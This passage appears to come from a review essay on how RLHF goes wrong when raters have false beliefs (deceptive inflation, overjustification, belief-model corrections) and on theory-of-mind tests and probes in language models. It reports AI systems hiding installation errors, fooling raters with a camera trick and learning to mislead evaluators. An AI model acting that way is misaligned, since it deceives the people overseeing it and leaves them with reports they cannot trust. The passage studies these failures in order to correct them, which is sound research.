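In one of their examples, an assistant has to install CUDA, a software package from Nvidia. The assistant can skip the installation, attempt it normally, or attempt it with an extra command that suppresses error messages. Suppose skipping is worth 0, a failed attempt with a visible error is worth −5, and a failed attempt with a hidden error is worth −6. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the assistant may have skipped the installation or hidden a failure. A trusting rater who thinks there is a 10% chance of a hidden failure values this log at 0.1 × (−6) + 0.9 × 0 = −0.6.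 Hiding the error therefore raises the rating of a failed installation from −5 to −0.6, although it makes the real outcome worse. It would lower the rating only if the rater thought the chance of a hidden failure was above five-sixths.

Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. A suspicious rater causes a different problem, overjustification, in which the system gives up too much to make its good work visible. They compare it to a PhD student who spends the whole of a weekly hour with an adviser describing last week's work, leaving no time to discuss what to do next. In their second example, the assistant installs NumPy, a package for numerical computing, and normal logging shows nothing if the installation succeeds. If the rater tends to assume from the lack of output that the assistant skipped the installation, the assistant learns to print a long log that the rater would rather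 not read.

They proved that these are the only two ways for RLHF to go wrong in this setting, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. For any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions,

apparent worth = true worth + average overestimate − average underestimate.

If a policy looks best but isn't, it has a higher apparent worth and a lower true worth than the truly best policy. The rater must therefore overestimate it more (deceptive inflation), underestimate it less (overjustification), or both. The only way to rule this out is to have a rater who knows exactly how the system tends to behave and reasons perfectly about it, which Lang and colleagues consider unrealistic.

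Developers who knew the rater's beliefs could do better by looking for the values of G whose belief-weighted averages explain the rater's choices. Sometimes this determines G up to a constant, which doesn't affect which policy is best, but sometimes it leaves very different values of G possible. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the rater thinks the two are equally likely and values the log at 5, then both outcomes may be worth 5, or the normal one may be worth −90 and the one with suppression 100. The rater would make the same choices either way. A system trained on the second interpretation would suppress error messages, even though the developers had described the rater's beliefs correctly.

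Lang and colleagues tested the correction on these two examples with a synthetic rater, a formula whose beliefs they had set themselves.

| Task | Rater's belief about a silent log | Ordinary RLHF | RLHF corrected for the belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA | 50% likely to hide a failure | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA | 90% likely to hide a failure | Installs with errors visible | Skips the installation (best) |
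| NumPy | 90% likely to mean success | Skips the installation | Installs with normal logging (best) |
| NumPy | 10% likely to mean success | Installs with a long log | Installs with normal logging (best) |

The correction found the best policy in three of the four cases. The paper attributes one of these, the second CUDA case, to luck, because the choices there were not enough to establish what the rater wanted. The NumPy results are clearer successes. With the same silent log, the assistant learned to skip the work when the rater was trusting and to print too much when the rater was suspicious, and the correction removed both errors.

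### Beliefs about features

Nobody who reads a log assigns a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced it. Lang and colleagues therefore suggested that it would be more practical to model what people expect about the features they care about. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, built a theory on this idea. In simplified notation, it has four parts:

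1. A list of features that matter to the evaluator, such as whether the robot grasped the ball and how much effort it used.
2. For each behaviour, its true features φ, a list of numbers saying how far each feature is really present.
3. For each observation, the believed features b, a list of numbers saying how far the evaluator thinks each feature is present.
4. A list of values v, saying how much the evaluator cares about each feature.

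The first three make up the belief model. The developers want to learn the values, v. A behaviour's true worth is v · φ, the sum of its true features φ, each multiplied by its value. The evaluator's rating is v · b, the same sum using the features the evaluator believes the behaviour has. Developers work out v from the ratings and the believed features, then apply it to the true features.

Take two features, grasping and effort, and two videos. The rater believes that video 1 shows a grasp and a normal amount of effort, (1, 1), and rates it 0.8. The rater believes that video 2 shows the same effort without a grasp, (0, 1), and rates it −0.2. Then

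value of grasping + value of effort = 0.8
value of effort = −0.2

and grasping is worth 1.0. Now suppose that video 1 showed the camera trick. Its true features were (0, 1), so its true worth was −0.2, the same as an honest failure. Ordinary training would have given it 0.8.

The developers also learned from the mistaken rating, because comparing it with the rating of video 2 showed how much the rater would value a grasp. They could learn this even though, if video 2 was what it seemed, the robot didn't grasp the ball in either video. Throwing out the rating of video 1 because the robot had fooled the rater would have lost this information.

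With video 1 alone, the developers would know only that the two values add up to 0.8. Grasping might be worth 1.0 and effort −0.2, or grasping might be worth 0 and effort 0.8 for its own sake. The trick would be worth −0.2 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. No number of further ratings of videos that the rater believes show (1, 1) would distinguish the two cases.

Lang and Forré's uniqueness theorem gives the condition for avoiding this problem. The ratings determine the true worth of every behaviour exactly when any change to the values that keeps every rating the same also keeps every behaviour's true worth the same. With video 1 alone, a developer could add 1 to the value of grasping and subtract 1 from the value of effort without changing the rating, but the trick would then be worth 1 less. Video 2 rules out this change because its rating depends on effort alone. Equivalently,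 it must be possible to get every behaviour's true features by adding and subtracting multiples of the believed ones. Developers don't need to recover every value. If grasping and effort always came in equal amounts, only the sum of their values would matter, and video 1 would be enough.

In practice, raters usually compare videos instead of scoring them, which reveals only differences in value. If a rater picks video 1 over video 2 about 73% of the time, the standard formula puts the difference at about 1.0. This gives the value of grasping but not the value of effort, which could be found by adding a third video in which the arm doesn't move.

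Ratings also contain errors, which matter more when the rater's beliefs about different videos are similar. Suppose the rater is sure of a grasp in one video and 90% sure in another, with equal effort in both. The ratings then differ by only a tenth of the value of grasping, so an error of 0.05 in either rating shifts the estimate of that value by 0.5. The 2024 analysis includes a related theorem about errors in the belief model. If the ratings would determine G given the correct beliefs, then small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in G. The size of the errors in G depends on how clearly the rater's beliefs distinguish one kind of behaviour from another.

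### Separating values from errors

The raters' choices in the robot hand example fit several explanations equally well. People usually assume that the raters wanted a grasp and made a mistake. But the raters may have wanted the hand in front of the ball and correctly seen that it was there. Or they may have wanted the robot to leave the ball alone and consistently picked the clip they liked less.

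*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that this difficulty is general. It describes a person by a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given the right planner. This is true because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the observed behaviour regardless.

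Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem holds even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation. So whatever an assistant does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which its choice is at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake.

Scientists who face several explanations of the same data usually prefer the simplest, and one might expect that to solve the problem here. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes an explanation. They found several absurd explanations that are about as short as any can be:

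- The person wants nothing and just behaves this way.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

Each needs little more than a description of the behaviour, which every explanation must contain anyway. Reversing a sensible explanation, so that the person wants the opposite and plans as badly as possible, also adds very little to its length. These results depend on a programming language that can express such reversals briefly, as ordinary ones can.

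They also conjecture that the explanation most people would accept is longer than the absurd ones. A realistic account of a person must include many details about biases. In one experiment they cite, people's willingness to pay for goods shifted with the last digits of their social security numbers, and the shift seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The shortest program is unlikely to include facts like that. But even without the conjecture, we can't distinguish a person's values from the opposite values by choosing the simplest explanation.

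This is a serious objection to learning values from behaviour alone, which Lang and Forré don't try to do. They assume that evaluators rate by adding up the values of the features they believe are present, which excludes the perverse planners. They also take the belief model as given. Their theorem is therefore consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's, but its conclusion depends on the accuracy of the belief model that developers supply. Suppose the developers in the two-video example swapped the rater's beliefs, using (0, 1) for video 1 and (1, 1) for video 2. The same ratings would then imply that effort is worth 0.8 and grasping −1.0. These values would fit the ratings perfectly, and the robot would learn to avoid grasping.

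Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding what they call normative assumptions, which are about what is reasonable to want and how it is reasonable to pursue it. Observation can't settle these questions. People often agree about when someone else has made a mistake, so they must share some of these assumptions, and a machine could use them too. Armstrong and Mindermann hoped that a small set would be enough to infer the rest from data.

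Some of the necessary assumptions about raters are easy to support. Developers know where the camera was, and they can ask raters whether they saw the hand touch the ball. The answer is itself more behaviour, so taking it at face value means assuming that raters honestly report what they think they saw. That is much safer than the assumption in ordinary RLHF that raters saw everything correctly. The objection shows that every method needs assumptions about the evaluator, which gives developers a reason to state them openly. It is a bigger problem for any hope that a system could discover human values just by watching people for long enough.

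### Belief models that need not be exact

Developers are unlikely to know exactly which features an evaluator thinks in, but Lang and Forré proved that they don't need to. A developer's model may use different features, and many more, provided that it covers the evaluator's model. It does so if, for any values the evaluator might have, some setting of the developer's model gives every observation the same rating and every behaviour the same true worth as the evaluator's model does. For example, an evaluator may think in terms of grasping and effort, while the developer's model uses finger positions, contact forces and motor power. The developer's model covers the evaluator's if these features can be combined to give both what the evaluator thinks about grasping and what really happened.

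If a covering model also meets the uniqueness condition, any setting of it that reproduces the ratings gives the correct worth for every behaviour. This is because a covering model, by definition, has a setting that matches the evaluator, and the uniqueness condition means that any other setting that gives the same ratings must also give the same true worths. Developers can therefore use whichever such setting their algorithm finds.

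Meeting one of these two requirements can make the other harder to meet. A model with more features is more likely to cover the evaluator's, but it can also explain the same ratings in more ways. In the worst case, a model with a thousand features needs ratings of a thousand observations that the evaluator understands in independently different ways. Adding features also doesn't correct a wrong account of what the raters believed. If the raters fell for the camera trick, a model in which they saw through it doesn't cover their beliefs.

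Lang and Forré propose building covering models from foundation models, which are large networks, such as language models, trained on very broad data. These networks turn their input into long lists of numbers, and some combinations of those numbers may correspond to the features people care about. Developers would derive one list from the full record of a behaviour, to represent its true features, and another from the behaviour as the evaluator would understand it, to represent the features the evaluator believes it has. They would then fit values to the ratings as in the two-video example, without having to write down the features by hand.

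The theorems about covering don't show that this would work, and Lang and Forré did not test it. Success depends on whether simple addition can extract what evaluators care about from the network's numbers, and on whether the network can represent a mistake that it wouldn't make itself. A vision model that judges depth well might register no grasp in the robot-hand video. If developers used that output as the believed features, they would conclude that the raters had knowingly approved of a hovering hand, and the correction would disappear. The network has to represent what the video looks like to someone who misjudges the depth, which is a version of the false-belief test.

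### Evidence from real evaluators

Studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of this approach, though none runs Lang and Forré's whole procedure. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) asked whether raters' beliefs about a system's capabilities affect their preferences. For example, if two clips both end before a robot has finished, a rater who thinks the robot is skilful may prefer the one in which it has started a difficult but promising movement, while a rater who thinks it is clumsy may prefer the safer one. In a study with human participants, they found that such beliefs significantly affect preferences and that simple interventions can change the beliefs. They also proved a limit on how much worse the trained policy can be, which depends on how far the raters' beliefs are from an ideal set. In simulations, it was often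 a mistake for raters to assume that the system would act optimally.

These results support the claim that a preference reflects beliefs as well as values. They also complicate the modelling, because a model based only on what the camera showed would omit what raters expected beforehand. *Confirmation bias* (2026) raises a similar difficulty about people who check the work of more capable AI models. Its reanalysis of an earlier, apparently successful method suggests that the human evaluators probably did well partly because they had knowledge the models lacked, an advantage that shrinks as models improve. A belief model for such evaluators would have to include their knowledge and biases.

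*TellOnce* (2026) provides some evidence on whether language models could supply these details. It tested a simulated user on records of five AI researchers working with coding agents. The records contained 357 moments when a researcher corrected the agent and 433 comparable moments when the researcher didn't. The simulator was good at predicting when a correction would come, scoring 0.906 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed corrections and false alarms. But it recovered the preference behind the correction in only about 67% of cases, and belief models need the reason for a rating as well as the rating.

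In *OdysSim*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a fairly small open model specifically to imitate human behaviour. The model came first or joint first on 8 of 23 simulation tasks, more than any single frontier model, and it reacted almost as real users do in a separate test of conversations with AI agents. These results are encouraging for simulating raters, but they concern only what the model writes. A model can imitate a rater's answer without separately representing what the rater believed.

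Without such help, developers have to specify the beliefs by hand. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) object that hand-written belief states do not carry over to the open-ended tasks that AI agents now do.

Another approach is to correct evaluators' beliefs before they give feedback, as OpenAI did with its white lines. *RLHS* (2025) applies this to AI consultants, which give advice whose results the user sees only later. Evaluators see a simulation of what would happen next and then rate the advice. Across three consultancy tasks and in experiments with people, users ended up substantially better off than with ordinary RLHF, and their satisfaction remained high. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for belief models, which have so far worked only with a synthetic rater in toy problems. But the method needs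 a good simulation of the consequences, and its developers acknowledge that a simple one may not be enough for long, multi-stage processes.

Lang and colleagues mention two further alternatives. Developers could combine a few expensive evaluations based on complete information with many cheaper ones based on partial information. Or evaluators could question the system about the things they can't see, though they would need some way to know that its answers are accurate. Developers can also show evaluators more and model their beliefs at the same time, because evaluators who see more make fewer mistakes that need modelling.

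### The model belongs to the training procedure

All of these proposals put the model of the evaluator in the training procedure. The finished system may not need one, as with the agent that backs up files. The software assistant in the 2024 experiments is an even clearer example. Lang and colleagues used the synthetic rater's beliefs to calculate the rewards, and a standard algorithm then computed the best action for each state. The result was an instruction to install NumPy with normal logging. To follow it, the assistant had to know the state of the computer but not what the rater thought of silent logs.

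A training procedure that ignores the evaluator's beliefs may even make a system more likely to model them, because a system that can tell trusting raters from suspicious ones can look better to both. Some language models trained to win raters' approval have learned to mislead them. If the training procedure corrects for raters' mistakes, the system can't score higher by exploiting them, so it gains less from learning what raters fail to notice.

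The foundation-model proposal makes this separation harder to maintain. The network that represents the evaluator's mistakes could be the one developers are training as an assistant, or a closely related one. Its representation of those mistakes would then also be available to the assistant.

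## Whether machines have a theory of mind

In *Machine Theory of Mind*, Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018) trained a small network called ToMnet to watch other programs move around a grid and predict what they would do next. ToMnet passed a version of the false-belief test. It had to learn how agents behave from examples, whereas Baker and colleagues had built the assumption that people act fairly efficiently into their models of inverse planning.

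### Predicting agents in a grid

ToMnet has three parts:

1. The character net takes in recordings of what an agent did in earlier grids and turns them into a list of numbers that describes this particular agent.
2. The mental state net takes in that list and the agent's moves so far in the current grid, and produces a second list.
3. The prediction net takes in both lists and the current state of the grid. It predicts the agent's next move, which objects the agent will take and where it will spend its time.

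ToMnet learned to predict agents' behaviour without being given their goals or how far they could see. In one experiment, it learned from 120 agents, some blind, some sighted but without memory, and some with both sight and memory. It then predicted the behaviour of 120 new agents after observing a few episodes of each. It also separated the memoryless agents into two groups that the researchers hadn't known about, one that explored by following the left-hand wall and one that followed the right-hand wall.

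In the false-belief test, each agent had to reach a star before going back for its favourite object. It could see only the five-by-five block of squares around it. Occasionally the objects swapped places as the agent stepped on the star. If this happened out of its sight, the agent set off for the old location, as Maxi goes to the cupboard. ToMnet was given the whole grid, including the swap, and still predicted that the agent would head for the old location. It slightly overestimated how much distant swaps affected the agents. Its predictions followed the same pattern even when its training had included no swaps.

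ToMnet had never seen an agent fooled in this way, so it is impressive that it could predict what a fooled agent would do. But this result doesn't answer Povinelli's challenge, because the rule "agents return to where they last saw the object" gives the same prediction without referring to belief, and ToMnet could have learned that rule from agents that were always right. Rabinowitz and colleagues conclude that a model of others' beliefs can arise simply from watching competent agents that see only part of their world, and they give no special credit to ToMnet's design.

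Rabinowitz and colleagues also built a version of ToMnet that predicts beliefs directly. They trained the agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict these reports from the agents' movements. It learned to predict outdated reports more often for agents with a narrower view. The researchers doubt that this method will scale, because it needs many accurate reports of what others believe. Developers who want to model human raters also lack a large supply of such reports.

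### Language models and the false-belief test

Language models can answer questions about false beliefs without being trained specifically to do so. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes the best-known test, by Michal Kosinski. A research assistant wrote forty new stories so that a model could not have memorised them, and GPT-4 solved about as many as six-year-old children do.

Tomer Ullman replied by making small changes to such stories. In one standard story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and so believes that it contains chocolate. Ullman made the bag transparent, but GPT-3.5 still answered as if the person couldn't see what was inside. He took such failures as evidence that the model had probably learned something other than theory of mind. One possible defence is that a model trained only on text has never seen a transparent bag, so its mistake may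 be about transparent bags rather than beliefs.

Melanie Sclar and colleagues later used a program to search for stories that are difficult for models. Sahin and colleagues report that accuracy on these stories fell to 9% for GPT-4o and 0% for Llama 3.1 70B. The scores are this low partly because the search was designed to find failures, and adults also get some altered stories wrong. These drops in accuracy are therefore weaker evidence against theory of mind than they first seem, unless people's accuracy drops much less on the same stories.

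Researchers also dispute what a pass would mean. Hu and colleagues describe three senses of "having" theory of mind. A system could give the answers humans give, or it could also compute them the way humans do. The third sense is more demanding and requires a theory-like model of how mental states produce actions, which the system runs backwards to infer the mental states, as in inverse planning. Kosinski's stories test only whether a system's answers match human answers.

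Several later studies made the questions harder or more varied. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2026) tested models on beliefs nested inside other beliefs. It used seven new stories of about 200 words, each with ten true-or-false statements about mental states and ten about facts. It counts "I think you believe" as second-order, one order higher than Chen and colleagues do, and goes up to the sixth order. GPT-4 matched adults overall and beat them at the sixth order, while Google's Flan-PaLM came close to them. GPT-3.5 and PaLM never scored above 65% at any order. LaMDA scored 50% throughout, the same as guessing.

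The human data in this comparison came from 29,259 responses by people in the UK, each of whom judged one statement. The researchers took the majority's answer to each statement as the human answer. This raises the human score on statements that most people get right and lowers it on those that most get wrong, which may matter at the sixth order. The models are also old, since the researchers tested them between February 2023 and January 2024.

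Newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) tested such models, including GPT-5, Grok-4 and Claude, on false-belief stories, stories involving sarcasm and bluff, and nested beliefs. These tasks came from a set of tests on which most language models scored below children aged seven to ten in 2023. The researchers also wrote new stories on Ullman's principles, because models could have seen his originals in training. The reasoning models coped better with changes in wording and plot. De Haan and colleagues think this is because these models find the correct answer more reliably, and see no sign that they reason about minds in a fundamentally new way. Even so, the results make Ullman's examples much weaker evidence about what current models can do.

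*CogToM* is the broadest of these tests. Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, more than 8,000 items based on 46 kinds of psychological task. The human participants were 49 annotators who validated the items. The models' results varied greatly across kinds of task, with persistent weaknesses in some, so it is risky to infer a general ability from false-belief stories alone.

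FANToM (Hyunwoo Kim and colleagues, 2023) tests whether a model can track who knows what in a conversation. Typically someone leaves, the others discuss something new, and the person comes back. The model must then say what that person believes, which participants could answer a question about the new information, and who has access to it. The strictest score gives credit for a conversation only if every answer about it is correct. On that score, graduate students got 87.5%, and GPT-4, the best model in 2023, got 12.3%.

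In a 2026 rerun on a fifth of the conversations, GPT-5.5 scored 67.4%, and Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each scored more than 60%. The rerun used a language model to mark the answers and the original used simpler text matching, so the scores are not exactly comparable, but the improvement is very large. Some of the remaining errors are like those of a three-year-old. In one conversation, Claude Opus 4.8 assumed that a man who had arrived late knew a story another man had told before he came in. Other errors come from too much caution. GPT-5.5, for example, left a participant off a list because he had never explicitly confirmed what he had heard. At least one question has a doubtful answer key, because a speaker appears to mistake one woman for another.

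The models did much better when choosing between two stated beliefs than when listing everyone who knew a given fact. The students did almost equally well on both kinds of question, probably because they worked out once who had heard what and answered every question from that.

### Correct answers and consistent models of minds

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can state the beliefs behind their answers. In its example, Alice puts a ball in a box, Bob leaves, and Alice moves the ball to a basket. A model may correctly say that Bob will look in the box, but also say that Bob thinks Alice believes the ball is in the basket. The second claim is wrong because Bob doesn't know she moved the ball, but a question about where he will look would not reveal the error.

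In the first stage, models read a story and listed the relevant facts and each character's beliefs. In the second, they labelled beliefs from the answer key, such as whether each was true or false, and whether it was private, shared or public. The researchers used 895 stories and ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro was best at listing beliefs, scoring 61.6 out of 100 on a measure that penalises both omissions and inventions. It also answered 80.7% of ordinary questions about the stories correctly. Gemma 3 27B came second at listing, with 58.0, but last of the nine models on the questions, with 54.0%. In the labelling stage, the best model was right 86% of the time overall, but no model scored above 75% at identifying who had access to the information.

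The absolute scores should be read with some caution. Human annotators wrote the answer key for only 21 separate stories, which the researchers used to choose a model to write the key for the rest. That model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, itself scored 72.9 against the human key for listing beliefs. Replacing the judge, GPT-5, with a Llama model raised the other models' scores by 14 to 19 points. The finding that listing beliefs and answering questions produce different rankings is more reliable. Neither ranking directly shows what a model represents, because a model could use a belief in its answer and still leave it off a list.

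*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard, under which a theory of mind must be a causal model of how beliefs, desires and costs produce behaviour. The model must be coherent, combining these causes systematically. It must also be abstract enough to work in situations that look different but have the same structure, and consistent, so that the mental states it infers from an action would lead it to predict that action. The model can meet all three conditions and still be wrong about people. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) similarly distinguishes causal theory of mind from an associative kind, which only maps cues about mental states to behaviour.

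Muchovej and colleagues designed two tasks with the same logical structure. In the first, a man stands beside a closed box, with a covered basket about fifty steps away. Each holds apples, oranges or both. He has beliefs about what is in them, and he may dislike one of the fruits. He should open the box unless he believes that it holds only the fruit he dislikes and that the basket has something better. In the second task, he is at a film festival, where a film starting in 5 minutes corresponds to the box and one starting in 90 minutes corresponds to the basket. Each may be an action film, a romance or both, and he may dislike one genre.

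The researchers gave GPT-4o every combination of beliefs, desires and actual contents, 243 in each task, and recorded the probability it gave to each action. In both tasks, its predictions were closest to those of a model that used beliefs, desires and costs together, which is some evidence of coherence. But the correlation between its predictions in the two tasks was only 0.48. When it had to infer mental states from actions, the correlation between the tasks was 0.78 for beliefs but only 0.18 for desires. GPT-4o was also inconsistent, because it did not reliably predict an action when the researchers gave it the beliefs and desires it had inferred from that action.

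The comparison between tasks may make GPT-4o's answers look slightly less coherent than they are. Walking fifty steps takes less than a minute, while seeing the second film means waiting almost an hour and a half longer, so someone with a single coherent theory might be less sure that the man would wait than that he would walk. This objection doesn't apply to the consistency test, which compares GPT-4o's answers within one task. A more serious limitation is that the results are old. Muchovej and colleagues ran the tests in November 2024, using only a May 2024 version of GPT-4o. They expected other language models to perform similarly, but a prediction about models of that period is weak evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

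### Predictions and actions

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that most theory-of-mind benchmarks are broken. They distinguish literal theory of mind, the ability to predict what others will do, from functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to others. Psychologists can usually assume that a person who makes a prediction will also use it, but Riemer and colleagues found that this assumption fails for language models.

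They measure functional theory of mind by regret, which is how much reward a player loses by not making the best response to its partner:

regret over T rounds = the sum, over all rounds, of (reward from the best response − reward the player received).

In one experiment, models played a hundred rounds of rock, paper, scissors against an opponent that made the same move every time. A win scored 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. If the opponent always plays rock, the best response is always paper, which scores 1 per round. A player who chooses at random scores 0 on average, so their regret, the shortfall from the best response, is 1 per round.

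| Player | Opponent's moves predicted correctly | Regret per round | Regret if it had acted on its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4% | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8% | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 92.1% | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 96.7% | 0.54 | 0.05 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled, 32B | 63.7% | 0.07 | 0.54 |

Llama 2 predicted its opponent's moves almost perfectly but played hardly better than chance. The chat version, which was further trained to follow instructions, predicted slightly worse but played slightly better. Riemer and colleagues find this intuitive, since predicting the next move in a list is close to what a language model does in pretraining, while choosing a good move is not. Even when the researchers told Llama 3 70B exactly what its opponent was about to do, it still played worse than the simple program.

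By contrast, the reasoning model in the last row played better than the simple program, although its stated predictions were much worse. Its success did not carry over fully to a more responsive opponent that played tit-for-tat, against which its regret in the same game was 0.91, compared with 0.22 for the program. But the result against the simpler opponent shows that a system can adapt to someone whose behaviour it can't correctly predict when asked.

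Riemer and colleagues think functional ability matters more than an explicit model of anyone's mind, which they don't require. Their test is therefore useful for judging an assistant, but less so for deciding whether it has theory of mind. The simple program adapts almost perfectly by tracking moves and rewards, yet nobody would say that it attributes beliefs. Adaptation is good evidence of mental-state attribution only in harder games, where partners know different things.

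*EnactToM* (2026) used tasks of this kind, in which agents in a simulated environment have to decide whom to inform and how to work through partners who can do only certain things. On the hard tasks, none of seven frontier models succeeded reliably across three attempts, though on average they answered 45% of the direct questions about beliefs correctly. On single attempts, Gemini Pro answered 63.3% of the questions correctly and completed 6.7% of the tasks. A failure to use beliefs can't explain the whole gap, because completing a task also requires planning and communication, and a single mistake in either can ruin an attempt even when the model was right about what everyone knew.

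Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, devised a simpler game with almost no planning. Two copies of a model each receive a profession and the same four words, and must pick the same word without communicating. Suppose one is a chef and the other a surgeon, and the words are "recipe", "scalpel", "knife" and "time". The best choice depends on who knows what:

- If both know both professions, they should choose "knife", which suits either of them.
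- If the chef knows about the surgeon but the surgeon doesn't know about the chef, they should choose "scalpel". The surgeon has no reason to think of cooking, and the chef should allow for that.
- If neither knows the other's profession, they should choose "time", which has nothing to do with either.

Each player also knows how much the other knows. A choice that people find natural without discussion is called a Schelling point, after the economist Thomas Schelling. Two players choosing at random would both pick the intended word about 6% of the time.

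Rocca and colleagues tested 14 models in 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always found the intended word in the first two conditions. Most of the other models, which were smaller, scored only 20 to 30% in the second, usually because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other didn't know. In the third condition, most models scored between 10 and 30% even when prompted to consider what the other player knew, and almost always failed without that prompting. Gemini 3.1 Pro also struggled without it. In their written reasoning, models often treated something only they knew as if both players knew it.

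Rocca and colleagues worked out the best choice themselves and scored the models against it, so the results don't depend on how people play. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the scenarios, which may have helped it because it chose the intended links between words and professions. But this advantage can't explain why it did much worse when neither player knew the other's profession. That failure is more informative because the word lists were the same and only the players' knowledge changed.

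### Representations of belief inside language models

All of these tests infer what a model represents from what it writes or does, but researchers can also examine its internal activity. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) studied Mistral-7B, a small open model, using short stories. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a colleague swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The researchers followed each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains almond milk" and recorded the activity of the model's attention heads, small components that move information between words.

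They then trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from this activity whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it. Probes on many heads could predict whether it was true. Most heads carried no information about Noor's belief, but probes on a group in the middle layers predicted it with over 80% accuracy. Some heads carried both kinds of information, so the model had separable information about what was in the pitcher and what Noor thought was in it.

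A probe can find information that the model never uses, so Zhu and colleagues tested whether altering the activity of selected attention heads would change the model's answers. They shifted the activity in the direction that the probes associated with a false statement that the character believes. Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 33% to 66%, but its accuracy when the character was right fell from 95% to 85%. Shifting the activity in random directions had almost no effect. The direction found with belief questions also improved accuracy on questions about what characters with false beliefs would do next, from 30% to 40%.

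The results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less clear. Its accuracy on false-belief questions rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of stories for which it got both versions right hardly changed, from 37% to 38%. The intervention seems to have made the model more likely to answer as if the character were mistaken, but not much better at recognising when the character was mistaken. Altering the activity affected both models' answers, but it clearly improved only Mistral's ability to distinguish the two cases.

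*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) proposes a mechanism by which a language model finds what a character believes. The model gives each character, object and state a tag for the order in which it appeared in the story, and links the tags together. A question about a character and an object then brings up their tags, which lead back to the linked state. As described, the same mechanism could also track facts that don't involve beliefs, such as which drawer contains which key.

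Sahin and colleagues tested how general such machinery is. They swapped the output of single attention heads between pairs of nearly identical prompts, and found that false beliefs share components with outdated photographs and copied variables in computer code. In the Qwen model they mainly studied, one group of heads in the middle layers registered whether a belief, photograph or variable differed from the current state. A mostly separate group in later layers retrieved the answer. When both the belief's accuracy and the correct answer changed, each head's effect was almost exactly the sum of its effects when each changed alone, with a correlation of 0.98 across heads.

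They then altered 22 of the model's 1,920 attention heads to test whether a signal from one kind of task would work in another. On belief questions, a signal from photograph stories pushed the model towards the other answer slightly more strongly than a signal from belief stories did. A signal from computer code had about three-quarters of the effect of the belief signal. Reversing the signals reversed the effects. Some other transfers were weaker. On code questions, a belief signal had only 36% of the effect of a code signal.

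This suggests a different reading of the earlier experiment. The direction that improved Mistral's answers was the one for false statements that the character believes. It could represent Noor's belief, or it could be a general signal that some record is out of date. The story has only two kinds of milk, so either would be enough to get the answer. Sahin and colleagues make a similar point about their own stories, and suggest testing with three or more possible answers, or with two characters who have different beliefs.

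People seem to be more specialised. Brain-imaging studies have found a region near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes that responds more to false beliefs than to false photographs, though researchers dispute how specific it is. Sahin and colleagues found no specialised components in language models using simple stories, but they don't rule them out. Even a shared mechanism would count as an implicit model if it lets the system track someone's false beliefs. It might also be difficult to remove without making the model worse at reading code.

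### What each kind of test can settle

The simplest way to test whether the agent that backs up files can represent its rater's false belief is to describe the situation and ask what a rater who reads only the report will think. This tests whether the agent can work out the answer when asked. That may be enough if developers want a separate network to supply the beliefs for a belief model, since they will always ask it directly. Even then, its answers need to be consistent. If they change when the description swaps the files for photographs or the rater for a customer, developers can't rely on the network for raters and tasks they haven't checked.

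An agent can answer accurately and consistently without using the answer in its work. To test whether it does use it, the developer could run the same backup twice, once with a rater who can see the folders and once with a rater who can't, and compare the reports. If the agent mentions the missing folder only to the first rater, it is adapting to what raters can see. The developer could not tell from the reports alone whether the agent represents the rater's beliefs or has learned a rule about which failures appear in logs. To help distinguish these explanations, the developer could alter the agent's internal representation of the rater's belief while leaving its information about the folders unchanged. Existing experiments of this kind use short stories and fairly small models, and an agent at work would be much harder to study.

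A poor result on one test also doesn't show that a model would do poorly on another. The DeepSeek model in the rock, paper, scissors experiment adapted well to an opponent whose moves it often predicted wrongly. An agent could likewise answer questions about its rater's beliefs badly and still have learned to write reports that the rater approves.

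## Whether modelling users makes assistants more useful

Developers ask their assistants to infer a lot about users. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally. Claude should also consider the goal behind a request, standards the user hasn't stated, and the user's long-term wellbeing. For the user who wants to "get rid of the error message", an unstated standard might be that the rest of the code stays unchanged.

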